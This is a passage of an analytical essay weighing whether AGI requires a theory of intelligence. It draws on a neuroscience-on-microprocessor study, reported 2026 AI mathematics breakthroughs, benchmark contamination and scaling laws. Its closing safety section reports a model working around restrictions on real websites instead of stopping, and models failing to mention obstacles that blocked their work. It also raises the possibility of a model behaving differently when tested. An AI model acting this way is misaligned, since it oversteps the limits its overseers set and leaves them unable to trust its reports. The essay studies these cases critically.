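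A working emulation would be a counterexample to the design-knowledge objection, because its makers could have a mind running on a computer without being able to explain how it thought. But Chalmers notes that copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. To improve on the original, the makers would have to learn something about how it works or change it by trial and error.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

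Some people expect that enough data about the brain will lead to a theory of how it works, which engineers can then use to build AGI. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this idea on a chip that people already understood completely, the MOS 6502. Early home computers used the chip, and Atari game consoles used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 through a microscope and worked out every connection between its 3,510 transistors. With that wiring diagram, a computer could simulate the chip perfectly and run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

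Jonas and Kording treated the three games as three kinds of animal behaviour and studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to small parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that some games needed and others didn't. A careless researcher could wrongly conclude that one of them was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

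The other methods were similarly misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods came close to showing what engineering students learn about how the chip works, that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

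Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the brain is very different from a chip, and methods that fail on a chip might do better on neurons. They also recorded the chip only while it was starting up the games, and simpler tasks might have revealed more. But most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and the researchers could measure and alter any part of it.

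If theory has to come first, AGI may be a long way off, since even perfect data about a brain might not produce the theory. This is a reason to expect a long wait only if premise 2 is true, and the experiment doesn't support premise 2. The chip is evidence on both sides. Its original designers understood it at every level, and could hardly have arranged 3,510 transistors correctly by chance. But the people who later copied it into software needed to know only the wiring and how a single transistor behaves. Copying a brain in the same way would still require finding out what a neuron does.

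## What systems built without a theory of intelligence have done

AI developers have neither a complete theory of intelligence nor a copy of a brain to work from, so the abilities of their systems are evidence about the design-knowledge objection. Supporters of the objection predict that such systems will fall short of AGI, but not how far short, so they can accept almost any single success without giving up the prediction. Deutsch's version is easier to test, because he thinks nobody can produce a system that creates new explanations without first knowing how minds do it. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material is also easier to test.

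The causal-history objection predicts nothing about behaviour, but people sometimes make a related claim that does. They say that any intelligence in a language model's output belongs to the people who wrote its training text. If a model only passes on other people's thinking, somebody must have had each of its ideas first, as Block's programmers had already thought of every pun their machine could make.

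### Six months of new mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for original ideas, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and programs can check the solutions. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first resolved a fairly famous problem in May 2026. The problem was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

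On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with complete computer-checkable proofs. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

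djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months, during this wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI is not only good at finding counterexamples, which a machine can look for by trying case after case.

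### An algorithm that theorists assumed did not exist

The clearest test of the claim about borrowed intelligence is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. A problem with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, and the hypothesis is that this fraction can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

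OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own a day later. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", while writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

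n × (log log n) / √(log n)

multiplied by a constant. The fraction of n shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is a half when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's version just tries every possibility.

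That doesn't affect whose idea it was. The algorithm can't have been in the training text, because nobody had found one. Since 1999, theorists had derived many results from the assumption that no such algorithm existed. Computational Complexity calls a new textbook of these results "badly timed". A model that only passed on what experts had written would have repeated their assumption.

People still posed the problem, trained the model and developed the mathematics it used. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as far from logic as the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of OpenAI's October proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that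 used it appeared in solutions to problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

Sauer deserves credit for the trick, but he hadn't seen that it would solve those two problems. Human mathematicians also depend on their predecessors. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that people already knew. If using known methods meant that the intelligence belonged to their inventors, hardly any mathematician could claim much intelligence of their own.

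The 3-SAT result refutes the simple claim that somebody else had already done the thinking. It neither supports nor refutes the causal-history objection, which someone could raise again by replying that combining old methods takes intelligence only when the thing combining them has the right kind of past.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. It is the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The closer the zeros are to that line, the better a simple formula predicts how many primes there are below a number x.

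In August 2026, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it drew on decades of human research to raise the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line. This limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ when x is 10¹⁶. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly √x, or 10⁸ for the same x.

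On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If such a polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 20 at every point being counted, there are at most five of those points.

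Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and he guided the search from there to the right setting for the real problem. In that setting, he and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that this was one of tens of suggestions that left him in awe, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

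The proof is therefore joint work, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the 3-SAT algorithm is. But it is better evidence against Deutsch's argument, because choosing the length of the chain required some understanding of what each link was for.

Deutsch could still say that a proof isn't an explanation. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, without an ordinary paper. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that other people matched the statement the code proves against the accepted version of the hypothesis, rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through several checking programs. So the proof is correct, but almost nobody can yet say why it works. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*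 (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary.

### Test scores and answers seen in advance

Developers usually measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If the questions are in the training text, a model can score well through memorization, a problem known as contamination.

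One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, with about a thousand new word problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on the new problems as on the old ones.

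In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them. If a model that can do 70 tasks out of 100 has also memorized the answers to ten more, it scores 80, but if faulty tests then reject 15 of its correct solutions, it scores 65. Someone who sees only the score can't tell how these faults have affected it.

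This worry largely doesn't apply to proofs of open problems, because a model can't remember a solution that nobody has written down. But a problem can seem open when its solution has already been published, although this is unlikely for one as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but it had only found existing solutions in papers that the keeper of the list didn't know about.

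A published proof also doesn't show how often the model failed. Solving 9% of 4,000 hard problems is extraordinary, but the model did not solve the other 91%.

### Work that models still do badly

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

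In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Even in mathematics, AI sometimes makes progress mainly by pushing an existing human method further. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A rule turns known solutions in whole numbers or fractions into new ones, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they didn't settle whether ranks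 have an upper limit.

Williams suggests that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Machines might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The way they are trained gives a reason to expect some gap of this kind. A proof checker can reliably score millions of attempts, but no program can reliably decide which of a study's findings matters most.

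This partly supports Deutsch, who thought that the lack of an automatic judge would stop developers. So far, that lack seems to have slowed them more in some subjects than in others. It is unclear whether they can overcome it in subjects such as Epoch's research, using expert ratings or something new, and this is the most promising open question for a defender of the design-knowledge objection.

### What experts expected

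In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the report of its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who responded, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey supports the design-knowledge objection less than it may seem to. A respondent might have thought that AGI needed a better memory or a new training method, and developers can add either without understanding intelligence. What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. For instance, reinforcement learning with automatic checks was becoming much more important around the time of the survey.

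Expert opinion on such questions has also been a poor guide recently, at least in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by about 2050. Williams reports that a group of forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A week before Alpöge's announcement, according to Mowshowitz, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. These mistakes about theorems don't show that the AAAI's respondents were wrong about AGI, but they do make the majority's doubt about what training can do weak evidence.

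#### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They took AGI to mean a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They answered the objection that language models don't set their own goals by saying that a system could be intelligent even if, like the oracle at Delphi, it only replied to questions. They also thought that it didn't need a body, since people would consider an alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio.

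Philosophers criticised these answers in the discussion at Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition measures a system against human abilities, and that some cognitive tasks people do involve controlling a body. The alien might therefore be very intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to feedback, and said the comment dismissed this in a few sentences.

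Tim Maudlin, who had raised the look-up table, also told another commenter that language models show an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The look-up table can't settle it, because language models are far too small to work as look-up tables.

Epoch's tests are a more direct problem for Chen and colleagues, because their definition is about what a system can do. They might answer that most people couldn't do Epoch's research either, yet nobody denies that those people have general intelligence. That is a fair reply about any single task. But a person who was bad at Epoch's work could get much better by doing it for a year, whereas a released model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again.

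### What developers know about their models

Developers know their recipe in great detail. They also know how much better a model will get at predicting text if they make it larger, which lets them plan expensive training runs in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

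Error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted error is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 (the terms shown are rounded). With ten times as many of both, which takes about a hundred times as much computing, the predicted error falls to about 1.81.

The formula summarizes measurements, much like the Wright brothers' figures for the lift of their model wings. It doesn't explain why the error falls at that rate or predict which new abilities, such as proving theorems, a model will have when the error reaches 1.81.

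Developers admit that they can explain little beyond this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In 2026 people also did not fully understand some of the models' results. The web page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

People who work with the systems also notice smaller things they can't explain. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an AI system, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. It did better when they added encouragement such as "You can do this", and Gómez-Serrano said they didn't know why.

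The mathematical results therefore came from systems whose makers had a training method and some reliable measurements, but no full explanation of how the resulting systems work. These systems aren't AGI by a demanding standard, so they don't refute the claim that AGI requires a theory of intelligence, but they make it harder to say which ability requires one. A defender of the claim who would have named original mathematics a few years ago now has to name another ability and explain why training won't produce it too.

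### Relying on a machine that nobody understands

The objection may be stronger as a claim about safety, which is how Yudkowsky now uses it. In this version, people can build an AGI without understanding it, but they can't know that it is safe to rely on.

People don't need to know how a machine produced a result if they can easily check it before acting on it. Mathematicians, for example, can rely on the Riemann proof without understanding Claude, or even the proof, because separate programs checked each step.

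Many results are harder to check. A model that runs a company's computers may do damage before anyone checks its work. In such cases developers depend on testing, which has a statistical limit. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a serious error, you can be about 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below one in 1,000. A company that gave it a million tasks could still face nearly 1,000 serious errors. Even this estimate holds only if the real tasks resemble the tests and the model doesn't behave differently when it is being tested.

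Reports from 2026 show developers discovering their models' habits after training. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than the previous one. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions in its coding tool by adding instructions, which didn't require knowing what in the training had caused the habit.

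We also rely on surgeons and pilots without understanding their brains, but we have long experience of people, and a new pilot's brain works much like those of earlier pilots. A new model may differ from the previous one in ways that nobody chose. Maudlin's point about origins has some force here, because people's shared history is a good reason to expect them to behave alike, and a language model doesn't share that history.

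So the safety version of the objection is reasonable for work that nobody can check in time. But it concerns a different kind of knowledge from the original objection. To find out whether a model will work around a restriction, engineers need to understand how that particular network responds to restrictions. A general theory of intelligence might not provide that understanding, and engineers might be able to gain it without such a theory.
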